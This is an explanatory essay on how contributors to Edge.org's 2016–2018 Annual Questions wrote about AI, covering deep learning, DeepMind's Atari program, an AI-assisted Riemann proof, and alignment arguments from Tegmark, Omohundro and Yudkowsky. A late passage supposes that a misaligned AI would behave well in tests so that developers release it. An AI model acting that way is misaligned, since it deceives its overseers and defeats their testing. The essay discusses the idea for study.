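# Artificial intelligence in Edge.org's last three Annual Questions, 2016 to 2018

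## The three questions, who answered them, and what was happening in AI

Edge.org is a website on which the New York literary agent John Brockman published talks and essays by scientists and other thinkers. From 1998 to 2018 he also asked his contributors an Annual Question and posted their answers there; most years' answers later came out as a book. Nearly 200 people wrote essays in response to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), including the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote a joint essay. The next three questions, which were Brockman's last, did not ask about artificial intelligence, so contributors who wrote about it had chosen the subject themselves.

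### Brockman's salon

The idea behind the Annual Question dates from the 1960s, according to Brockman's preface to Edge's final round, *What Is the Last Question?* (2018). His friend James Lee Byars, a conceptual artist, wanted to put the world's most sophisticated minds in one room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. On 26 November 1968, Byars spent an hour live on Belgian television telephoning the composer John Cage, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the futurist Herman Kahn and others to ask each for a single question, without explanation. Byars never filled the room. By Brockman's account, he called the hundred people he had chosen, and seventy hung up.

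From 1981 to 1996 Brockman ran a looser version of Edge called the Reality Club, whose members met in restaurants, lofts and museums to present their work for the others to challenge. He moved it online as Edge in 1997.

Brockman invited the contributors himself, and his choice had a commercial side. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *this years edge question* (2018), described him as agent to many scientists who write popular books, including Coyne. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Edging in*, joked about the years he had waited for his first invitation, which came for the 2016 round. Brockman was looking for members of the "third culture" he had announced in a 1991 essay, scientists who write directly for the public and so take over the role of the literary intellectual. Such people write well and like large ideas, but they don't represent scientists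 as a whole, and they represent AI researchers even less.

In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported, based on Edge's tax filings, that Edge's largest donor by far was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had gone to prison for procuring a minor for prostitution. The reporters found that his connection to Edge gave him access to leading scientists and technology figures, and that he attended at least two Edge dinners in 2011, after his release.

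### What each question let people say

The 2016 question had two parts. The title of Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016) gives the first, and the second asked what makes the news important. The answers were short essays. Totals vary, probably because a few people were late. MetaFilter's *Edge Question 2016* (2016), a discussion thread that opened on the morning of 1 January 2016, gave 194 responses and 133,000 words. *The 10 edgiest innovation ideas of 2016* (2016), an article that Edge reposted on 6 January, gave 197. Edge's own list of contributors has 198 names, which is the figure to use.

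Brockman introduced the round with a remark by Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, that science is the only news, because human affairs repeat themselves and science does not. He also reprinted his 1991 essay, whose list of scientific topics then prominent in the press already included artificial intelligence, neural nets and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by hand). Since AI had already been news 25 years earlier, a contributor who chose it in 2016 had to say what had changed. A question about news encourages contributors to report an event and explain why it matters. That works very well for a new result in machine learning, but rather badly for a danger that nobody has yet met, unless the writer can connect it to a recent event.

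For its twentieth anniversary, Edge asked *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017). Brockman dated his introduction 1 January 2017 and counted 206 contributors and 143,000 words, so the average essay ran to just under 700 words, much as in the year before. His model was Richard Dawkins's "meme", a technical coinage that entered ordinary speech. The natural way to answer was to define a term and argue for its wider use. A writer could explain one idea from AI research with some care and had less reason to make forecasts.

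The last round came a month later in the year than the other two. Nautilus' *What Question Will You Be Remembered For?* (2018), published on 6 February, dates Brockman's announcement to the week before. Brockman wrote that he had run out of questions, so he asked each contributor for "The Last Question", the one for which that person would be remembered. He returned to Byars's old rule of one question and no explanation. The site carries 284 questions, and the mathematics blog Math-Frolic (2019) also counted 284. The site's list of names has only 283 because it omits the artist Matthew Ritchie, whose question does appear.

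A one-sentence question can mean a good deal, but readers have to guess at most of it. Aaronson asked whether we can program a computer to find a string of 10,000 bits that holds more usable wisdom than any human being has ever expressed. In ordinary text encoding, 10,000 bits are about 1,250 characters, or a longish paragraph. There are 2^10,000 strings of that length, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so if such a wise string exists, it is among them, and the whole difficulty is finding it. On his blog, which Nautilus quoted, but not on Edge, Aaronson explained that he had wanted to allude to several things at once, including the physical limits of computation, the prospects for superintelligent AI, and the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently is also one that it can solve efficiently. When a reader complained that the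 question was vague, Aaronson agreed in *Three updates* and asked how any question precise enough to answer could be put forward as the last one.

For other questions, no blog post explains what the contributor meant. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld asked on Edge whether it is possible to control a system capable of evolving. He could have meant bacteria, economies or self-improving software. Such ambiguity makes the 2018 round harder to use as evidence of opinion, since a question about superintelligence may come from someone who expects it, dreads it or finds the notion silly.

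The most common complaint about the rounds was that contributors advertised themselves. On MetaFilter, one reader wondered whether the 2016 answers would have been better if people had not taken "interesting" to mean whatever would best sell their own research area. Another replied that this was the point, since Brockman is a literary agent and many contributors were there to promote their popular science books. Nautilus found the same habit in 2018, when many of the academics simply restated a research target, and gave the example of the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who asked how changes in the marginal tax rate would affect effort and motivation. Aaronson wrote that he was not thrilled with his own question, but that he had learned from the others how hard it is to ask something that does not amount to asking when the world will recognise the importance of one's research topic.

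### AI between 2015 and 2018

AI in these years was mostly deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Such a network is a long chain of simple calculations, with an adjustable number for the strength of each connection. Training uses examples to adjust these numbers slightly, many times, until the network's outputs are right. In 2012 a deep network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years deep learning dominated speech recognition and much of computer vision. DeepMind combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In February 2015 the company published a program that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games using only the screen's pixels and the score.

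Each of these systems did one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do, but it did not exist. Superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, was further off still. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the word familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. A program that learns to raise a score will do whatever raises it, even if its designers intended something else.

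In the best-known AI event of the period, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at the board game Go in October 2015. DeepMind kept the match quiet until its paper appeared in *Nature* on 27 January 2016. The 2016 contributors, who were writing about the year's most interesting news, therefore wrote after the match but before it was made public.

| Date | In AI | On Edge |
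|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Researchers sign an open letter on keeping AI robust and beneficial | The round on machines that think |
| February 2015 | DeepMind publishes its Atari program in *Nature* | |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui in private, 5–0 | |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI | |
| 1 January 2016 | | The news round goes online |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo | |
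| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 | |
| 1 January 2017 | | The concepts round |
| January 2017 | AI researchers meet at Asilomar in California and agree on 23 principles | |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 | |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero learns Go without any human games | |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero does the same for chess and shogi | |
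| About 1 February 2018 | | The last questions |

Contributors could mention AlphaGo in their 2017 answers, and it could have influenced their 2018 questions. If it turns up in a 2016 answer, the writer was one of the few latecomers or added the passage afterwards, perhaps for the book HarperCollins published in 2017. All three rounds were over before OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models in June 2018. The learning machines that contributors write about play games, label pictures or recommend products, and none of them can hold much of a conversation.

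### Who was there

Edge's list of contributors for 2018 includes four people closely associated with the risks of advanced AI who were on neither of the previous two lists: Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Bostrom; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk; and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had been warning about badly specified objectives for some years, is on none of the three lists. Peter Norvig of Google, his co-author on the standard AI textbook, is on the 2017 list only. The DeepMind founders did not contribute again after 2015.

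People involved in the debate over AI risk still contributed. Tegmark, who led the Future of Life Institute, answered all three questions. So did Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that almost any capable goal-seeking system would act to preserve itself and acquire resources, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with Tallinn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic about the dangers of AI, answered in 2016 and 2018.

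The lists show who answered but not whom Brockman invited, so we don't know whether Yudkowsky or Russell declined in 2016 or were never asked. Most of the best-known people working on alignment were absent in 2016 and 2017, so a shortage of answers about it in those years would not show that people in the field had lost interest. Only two of the four newcomers in 2018 mentioned AI in their questions. Yudkowsky asked about aligning AGI, and Tallinn asked how superintelligent AIs would reason about one another. The other two newcomers were Bostrom and Ord.

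### How many of the last questions were about AI

By a hand count, 35 of the 284 questions in the 2018 round, about one in eight, are related to AI. The count includes any question that names AI or superintelligence, or that has a machine, robot or algorithm doing mental work. Eleven of the 35 use the words AI, AGI, superintelligence or superintelligent. For comparison, the word "consciousness", long a favourite topic on Edge, occurs in nine questions.

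Some questions were hard to classify. The count includes questions from the psychologist Kurt Gray, who asked what will happen to love once we can design the perfect robot lover, and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who asked what the optimal algorithm for discovering truth is. It excludes twelve borderline questions. Among them, Rees asked whether post-humans will be organic or electronic, and the investor Juan Enriquez asked "So, before The Singularity...?", referring to a supposed moment when technical progress runs away from human control. Counting all twelve would raise the share to about one in six. Any such count also depends on the asker's wording. Clifford Pickover, a writer on mathematics, asked whether humans will ever prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The count excludes his question because he didn't mention a machine, although the word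 "humans" leaves open the possibility that a machine could prove it.

The complaint about self-promotion explains only a small part of the figure. Most of the 35 had jobs outside computing, among them the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, the novelist Ian McEwan, the architect Greg Lynn and Seirian Sumner, who studies the behaviour of social insects. Several people with a professional stake in AI used their one question to ask about other subjects. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, asked how diverse life is in the universe. Jordan Pollack, who had worked on neural networks and artificial evolution since the 1980s, asked about blockchain.

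## What learning machines could and could not do

The 2018 contributors gave no reasons for their questions, so the 2016 essays are a better guide to what contributors thought machines could do. Aaronson, who read more or less all of those essays, thought the gene-editing technique CRISPR was probably the most common subject, with deep learning among several others that kept coming up. He named six people who wrote about progress in deep learning: Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Andy Clark, the psychologist Jamshed Bharucha, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, David Dalrymple of the MIT Media Lab, and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and investor. Most of the six were enthusiastic, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from the same results.

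### Meaning from statistics

Omohundro, in *Deep Learning, Semantics, And Society*, called deep neural networks the most exciting recent development in technology and science. They were soundly beating other methods at recognising speech and images, translating, discovering drugs and playing video games. More than 300 deep learning start-ups had attracted over $1.5 billion. One company's industrial robot had learned in eight hours to pick a part out of a jumbled bin, a classic problem in robotics. He attributed the timing to the web, which supplied training sets of millions of examples, and to graphics processors, which made the calculations affordable. Students were finishing class projects in a few months that would have been major research programmes ten years earlier.

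He also made a bolder scientific claim, that the networks were shedding light on how we represent and manipulate meaning, which he considered the most important scientific question of our time. An older tradition translates language into logic using rules that someone has to write. In Montague semantics, for example, "every dog barks" becomes a formula meaning that for any x, if x is a dog, then x barks. A network instead turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, and learns the numbers from examples.

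Omohundro's main example was Word2Vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that learns to predict a word from the words around it, or the other way round. After training, its vectors can be added and subtracted so that king − man + woman = queen. Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for sex. If king is (0.9, 0.8), man is (0.1, 0.8) and woman is (0.1, −0.7), the result is (0.9, −0.7), which should be the vector for queen. Real vectors have hundreds of unlabelled numbers. The arithmetic works because swapping "king" for "queen" changes the surrounding words in the same way as swapping "man" for "woman". Both swaps turn "his lunch" into "her lunch", for example. Training on a great many such sentences adjusts the vectors to fit this pattern. Paris − France + Italy gives Rome in the same way. Similar arithmetic worked in a network that generated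 images, where a man with glasses, minus a man without them, plus a woman without them, produced a woman with glasses.

The equation is only approximate. The program looks for the word nearest to the result, and it normally has to ignore the three words used in the sum, since otherwise the nearest is often "king" itself. Word2Vec also gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. But Omohundro was right about the general direction. He regarded the results as a triumph for distributional semantics, the 1950s proposal that meaning comes from the contexts in which words occur. Today's language models also learn by predicting text, though they compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, and they don't need anyone to translate sentences into logic first.

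Most of the prize-winning networks only classified or evaluated their inputs. Newer ones could learn to take actions that earn rewards, which made them better at finding surprising ways to reach a result. He expected that the next generation would build models of the world and reason about which action is best, and that people would have to choose the goals of such systems very carefully. He also wanted new social structures to help integrate the technology, but did not describe any.

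### How a network learned to play Atari games

DeepMind's Atari program was the best-known recent example of a network that acts. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had already discussed an early version that played seven games in his answer to Edge's 2015 question. He compared it to a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had trained at IBM in the 1990s. That program played against itself, learned only which side had won each game, and reached the level of a world champion. Likewise, the only feedback the Atari program got was the score. The version that DeepMind published in *Nature* worked as follows:

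1. The program shrinks the last four screen images to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds them to the network. A single image shows where the ball is, and four show which way it is moving.
2. For each possible joystick action, the network outputs a number. The number estimates how many points the program will collect from now on if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can, with later points counting slightly less.
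3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random, so that it also tries things it would otherwise avoid. At the start, nearly all its moves are random.
4. It stores each moment of play: the screens before, the action, the points scored and the screens after.
5. It keeps drawing stored moments at random and uses them to correct the network's estimates. The corrected value is the points just scored plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next screen.

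In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network's estimate for moving right is 2.0. The program moves right and scores nothing, but the highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 3.0. The corrected value is 0 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, so the old estimate was too low by 0.97, and training adjusts the network's connections to bring the estimate closer to 2.97. Over many corrections, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to the moves that made the hit possible. This is Q-learning, a method from around 1990, with a deep network supplying the estimates.

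Training also requires a way to determine which of the network's many connections to change, and by how much. Dalrymple explained in *Differentiable Programming* that back-propagation does this using the chain rule from calculus. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6, when the correct output is 5. Raising the first multiplier by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03, while raising the second by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.02, so training lowers both, and the first one more. Back-propagation finds these rates for every connection in one pass, working backwards from the output.

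Dalrymple's second ingredient was weight-tying, the use of identical copies of one component in many places. In the Atari network, copies of the same small pattern detector cover the whole screen, so whatever the network learns about a ball on the left also applies to a ball on the right. Dalrymple compared these components to functions that a programmer writes once and calls many times. He predicted programming languages in which people would sketch a program and back-propagation would fill in the details. Researchers now work in much this way, using software that computes the derivatives of ordinary code.

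Kelly, in *Synthetic Learning*, found it profound that DeepMind had taught its system to learn to play games rather than to play them. That summary is fair, but Kelly called the method unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels or rewards, and this program depended on a reward. In another passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Kelly described the program's progress at Breakout. It played almost randomly at first, missed one ball in four after half an hour, and never missed after an hour. In the second hour it began to tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared the bricks from there. The program found this trick without being shown, but Kelly was wrong to write that no human player had ever discovered it, because Breakout players had known it for a long time.

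DeepMind tested its program on 49 games and reported a level comparable to a human's on 29 of them, meaning at least 75% of a professional tester's score. The program scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key before earning any points, because random moves almost never reached the key. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so skill at Breakout did not carry over to Pong.

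### Data or algorithms

Q-learning was more than twenty years old when researchers used it to master Atari games. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Wissner-Gross describes this delay as typical. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
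| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that data might be what holds AI back, and that the algorithms for the next breakthroughs may already be published. If so, deliberately building good datasets could speed up progress tenfold. He complained that funding and careers had gone to people who invent algorithms. He also suggested that friendly AI might be easier to get from friendly datasets than from friendly algorithms.

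He used only six cases and chose them himself, along with what counted as the main algorithm and dataset in each. Researchers also tend to assemble a dataset when they think a problem is nearly within reach, so a new dataset doesn't prove that they had been waiting for data. They could have been waiting for faster computers, which the table leaves out. The Atari case fits especially badly because its "dataset" was a collection of games, and the program generated its own examples by playing them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without any human games, is even harder for his theory to explain.

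In another objection, Dalrymple argues that large companies had always applied data and computing power to many kinds of machine learning, but the other kinds had improved much less than deep learning. Something about the method must therefore matter as well.

Wissner-Gross wrote that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might within a few years let machines write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised examinations, or even pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Language models trained on a large part of the web now pass such examinations, and people regularly mistake them for humans. He was right that text would be enough to teach a machine these things, but existing algorithms and hardware were not enough. The transformer, the network design that made such models practical, dates from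 2017, and training the models took far more computing power than anyone was using in 2016.

### Performance and competence

In his 2016 answer on Edge, Brooks accepted that deep learning's performance was stunning and that speech recognition had suddenly become good enough to use. He objected to what people inferred from this. When a person translates a story about a terrorist attack, we can assume they know which characters are grieving and which feel they have succeeded. A translation program can produce the same sentences without that understanding. Brooks had already made the point in the title of his 2015 answer on Edge, "Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger".

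He thought that much of the alarm about superintelligence came from eminent people outside the field, who imagined a future AI so far beyond the present kind that it amounted to magic, from which any consequence could be derived. Edge headed the front page of that year's round with the words "I am both thrilled and frightened" from one outsider, the physicist and Nobel laureate John Mather. His essay asked how you would know whether to trust your robot and when people would be obsolete. Scientific American's *What's the Biggest Science News?* included the word "obsolete" in a list of overblown claims about how science would soon transform us.

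Clark's *Imaging Deep Learning* offers good evidence for Brooks, though it was not written to support him. Clark worried that networks do not reveal what knowledge they rely on, although they already influenced bank loans, healthcare and dating. He described inceptionism, a technique that Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues had published in June 2015. Normally, training changes a network's connections until it labels images correctly. Mordvintsev's team kept the connections fixed and instead adjusted an image of random noise until the network classified it as, say, a banana. The result shows roughly what the network associates with the label. When they asked for a barbell, they got barbells with a ghostly muscular arm attached, probably because people are holding the barbells in many photographs and nothing in the training had separated the weight from the arm. The network could label barbells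 well without having the concept, and its test scores would not have shown this.

Jason Wilkes asked in 2018 why machines' errors differ so much from ours. Part of the answer, as with the barbell, is that a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including ones that people ignore or cannot see. In 2014, researchers at Google added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked unchanged to a human, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

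Clark's concept for the 2017 round, prediction error minimisation, gives some reason to doubt that prediction and understanding are so far apart. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and mainly processes the difference between prediction and report. If you lift a mug that you expect to weigh 400 grams, it may feel like 150. If your brain then counts the new signal four times as much as the old expectation, its revised estimate is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 150 = 200 grams, and further signals will bring it closer to 150. You can also reduce an error by acting, such as by moving your hand to where you predicted it would be. Critics object that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprises would sit in a dark room. Defenders answer that animals also expect to be fed and warm, so the dark room would soon produce large errors. If the theory is even partly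 right, a system that learns to predict well enough may acquire a model of what it is predicting, and Brooks's distinction becomes a matter of degree.

That is more or less what happened with translation. A current language model can translate Brooks's story and also answer his questions about who is grieving. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, asked in 2018 why people reason so much more flexibly than machines. At the time, a program like DeepMind's had to learn each new game from scratch. Researchers were already working on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. For example, a network trained on millions of ordinary photographs needs far fewer X-rays to learn to spot a fracture. Language models take this a long way, since one model can do thousands of tasks without separate training for each. People still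 learn from much less data, as the Atari tester did, so part of Marcus's question remains open.

Brooks's prediction about cars has held up better. He expected fatal accidents, then more caution than was statistically justified, and a long wait before driverless cars mixed freely with human drivers. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company suspended its tests. Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of Phoenix.

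In 2018, the psychologist Christopher Chabris asked how complex the simplest machine would have to be at the start to reach human-level intelligence by learning. For people, the genome sets a rough upper limit on the inherited part of the design. It has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or some 775 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. The starting design of a language model is much smaller. A programmer can write the network and its training procedure in a few hundred lines, not counting the standard software underneath, and nearly all the complexity comes from the data. This is roughly what one would expect from Dalrymple's two simple ingredients and Wissner-Gross's point about datasets. Joscha Bach, who wrote on Edge in 2016 that everything is computation, made a related point when he described knowledge as something that keeps moving along a gradient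 through possible views of the world. Training also moves a network's connection strengths along a gradient.

### Whether humans would prove the Riemann hypothesis

Brooks's most specific claim was that deep learning by itself would not solve problems involving spatial or deductive reasoning. He also saw no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of breakthroughs. Mathematics is a good test of both claims, since a proof is a long deduction in which every step must be correct.

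Pickover asked on Edge in 2018, "Will humans ever prove the Riemann Hypothesis in mathematics?" The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about a million.

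In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had failed, but in the attempt it had raised the minimum share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September an internal OpenAI model settled another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had found "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

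Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says they confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and not an easier one, that dozens of people had compiled it without errors, and that several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 modules, all of which passed, and finds that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Bach had written that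 to compute means "to actually do all the work", and that proving is another word for computing. This proof, which is too long for a human to check line by line, is a very literal example.

This case does not refute Brooks's claim, which was about deep learning "by itself". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he might combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion at a late stage, and Lean checked the proof. But Brooks also saw no reason to expect a sudden series of breakthroughs, and one did occur, at least in mathematics, where these three results came within four months.

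The answer to Pickover is less clear, because he asked about humans. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated only Alpöge and did not mention Claude, but Alpöge gave Claude some of the credit. The proof also came without a paper explaining it. Clark had complained in 2016 that networks do wonderful things without revealing what knowledge they rely on. Mathematicians can inspect every step of this proof, but they still have to work out which ideas make it succeed.

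## Whether advanced AI can be made to do what people want

Lean could check the Riemann proof because mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what the hypothesis states. Nobody can specify as precisely what people want from a machine that acts in the world. In 2016 Max Tegmark argued that people must solve such problems before the machines arrive, and in 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to do it in time.

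### Tegmark's race

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark wrote that the fate of humanity depends on a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He gave five headlines from 2015 as signs that the race was intensifying. Three were about AI: DeepMind's Atari program, a self-driving car that had saved a life in Seattle, and a Pentagon request for $12 billion for AI weapons. The other two were about gene editing of human embryos by Chinese scientists and a Russian plan for a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would leave long-lasting fallout.

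He argued that power grows faster and faster because each breakthrough helps engineers make the next, while wisdom has mostly come from mistakes. People invented fire and later the fire extinguisher, cars and later the seat belt. This worked as long as people survived their mistakes and could learn from them. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, the first serious mistake might be the last, so people need to gain the wisdom before they make one.

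Tegmark also asked why people manage their technology so badly. He borrowed Jaan Tallinn's answer that their incentives lead them into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, though everyone would be better off changing together. For example, a fishing crew that stays in port to save the stock loses its catch, and the other crews take the fish anyway. Tegmark's remedy was partly technical and partly social, with stronger incentives for those who develop and control technology to make it beneficial. He was pleased that research on keeping AI beneficial had gone mainstream in 2015 with many millions of dollars in donations. His own Future of Life Institute had given about $7 million of that to 37 research teams in July. The essay does not describe how an AI system might go wrong or what the researchers were working on.

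In his nuclear example, people did learn from mistakes, since engineers added many of the safeguards on the weapons after accidents and false alarms. But they were also lucky. Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions when nuclear war almost started by accident. If each of twelve such incidents had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all of them was 0.95^12, or about 54%.

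The Manhattan Project is a better example for Tegmark. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They could not test this safely, but Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would lose heat too quickly to keep going, and others checked the problem again before the first test in 1945. They could do this because they already understood the relevant physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained network will do, and in 2015 the most advanced learning agents played video games. It is hard to design safety measures for a technology before anyone has built it, and much of the alignment research since then has used language models that did not exist when Tegmark wrote.

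So his premise probably holds only in a weaker form. People need to solve the problem before a system can do irreversible harm, but they may first have a period when systems are advanced enough to learn from and still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Whether they solve it in time depends heavily on how long that period lasts.

Two other contributors mentioned alignment briefly in 2016, Omohundro in his remark about choosing goals and Alexander Wissner-Gross in his remark about friendly datasets. John Mather's worry was more general.

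### The 2017 concepts

A round about neglected concepts would have been a good place to introduce the word "alignment". None of the first 106 essay titles in the round's book, Brockman's *This idea is brilliant* (2018), names alignment or AI safety. Some people who might have written about the subject chose others. Tegmark wrote about substrate-independence. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (Future of Life Institute, *Identity, Information & the Nature of Reality with Anthony Aguirre*, 2020), wrote about information that comes from pointing to one case among many. For example, picking out one eight-digit binary string from the 256 possible ones creates eight bits of this information. His essay *Indexical Information* (2017) applies the idea to physics and the self, and does not mention the risks of AI.

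In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one. The mathematician Daniel Rockmore (2017), in *The Trolley Problem*, argued that engineers now have to build answers to such questions into machines, because any automated decision ranks some outcomes above others. A driverless car may have to choose between hitting a teenager on a bicycle and hitting two people in a stopped car. A program that selects news also has values built into it, and may gradually change its readers' values.

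Rockmore asked which values to put into machines, and assumed that engineers could put them in once they had decided. Alignment researchers doubt that assumption. Even with cars, the dilemma of choosing between victims has mattered less than getting the car to do what everyone agrees it should. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did not face that dilemma. Its software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not brake in time.

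Omohundro (2017) addressed the subject in one sentence near the end of *Costly Signalling*, an essay about peacocks, bitcoin and college degrees. He wrote that AI systems, if people design them properly, can reliably reveal what is on their minds, which would make costly signals unnecessary. A signal of a hidden trait is reliable, he explained, if faking it costs more than the faker would gain. If a degree leads to jobs worth an extra $50,000, for example, and earning it takes the equivalent of $30,000 in effort for a good worker and $70,000 for a bad one, only the good worker gains by getting it. Employers can then trust the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

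An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' would gain a great deal by behaving well in tests, because they would then release it, and it would give up very little by doing so for a few weeks. By Omohundro's rule, good behaviour in tests is therefore a poor signal. Developers would have to look inside the system instead, and the picture of a barbell with an arm attached gives an idea of how far methods for doing that had got by then. Neither Omohundro nor Rockmore set out the alignment problem as such.

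### Yudkowsky's limited task

At least six questions from 2018 relate to whether people can control advanced AI, but four of them mention neither AI nor machines.

| Contributor | What the question asks | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | How to align an AGI fastest on one limited task that would save the world | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Whether a superintelligent AI will act mostly on its reasoning about others like it | Yes |
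| Brian Christian | Whether intelligent life must end up under a single decision-maker | No |
| Nigel Goldenfeld | Whether anyone can control a system that can evolve | No |
| Nick Bostrom | Which questions people should leave alone | No |
| Toby Ord | What people can do now that will matter most over a billion years | No |

Yudkowsky's question on Edge contains most of a strategy, in which an aligned AGI would save the world from unaligned AGI by safely carrying out a single task. He explained his reasons that same month in a podcast with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, which his institute, MIRI, transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

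He asked for the fastest way because he feared that someone could build a careless version of AGI two years before anyone could build an aligned one. During those two years, nobody would have a safe system to defend everyone else. He did not think alignment was impossible, and guessed that a textbook from sixty years in the future might make it look fairly simple. He also did not expect a clear signal to start work. He said that two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them had thought flight was fifty years away.

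Yudkowsky distinguished between narrow and ambitious alignment. An ambitiously aligned AI would do the right thing in general and bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation, while a narrowly aligned one might cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world. His favourite example of a narrow task was to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, on a plate. This involves no moral dilemma of Rockmore's kind, but the AI would have to invent new biotechnology. Yudkowsky thought that getting it to do this without also doing something terrible was at least 90% of the work.

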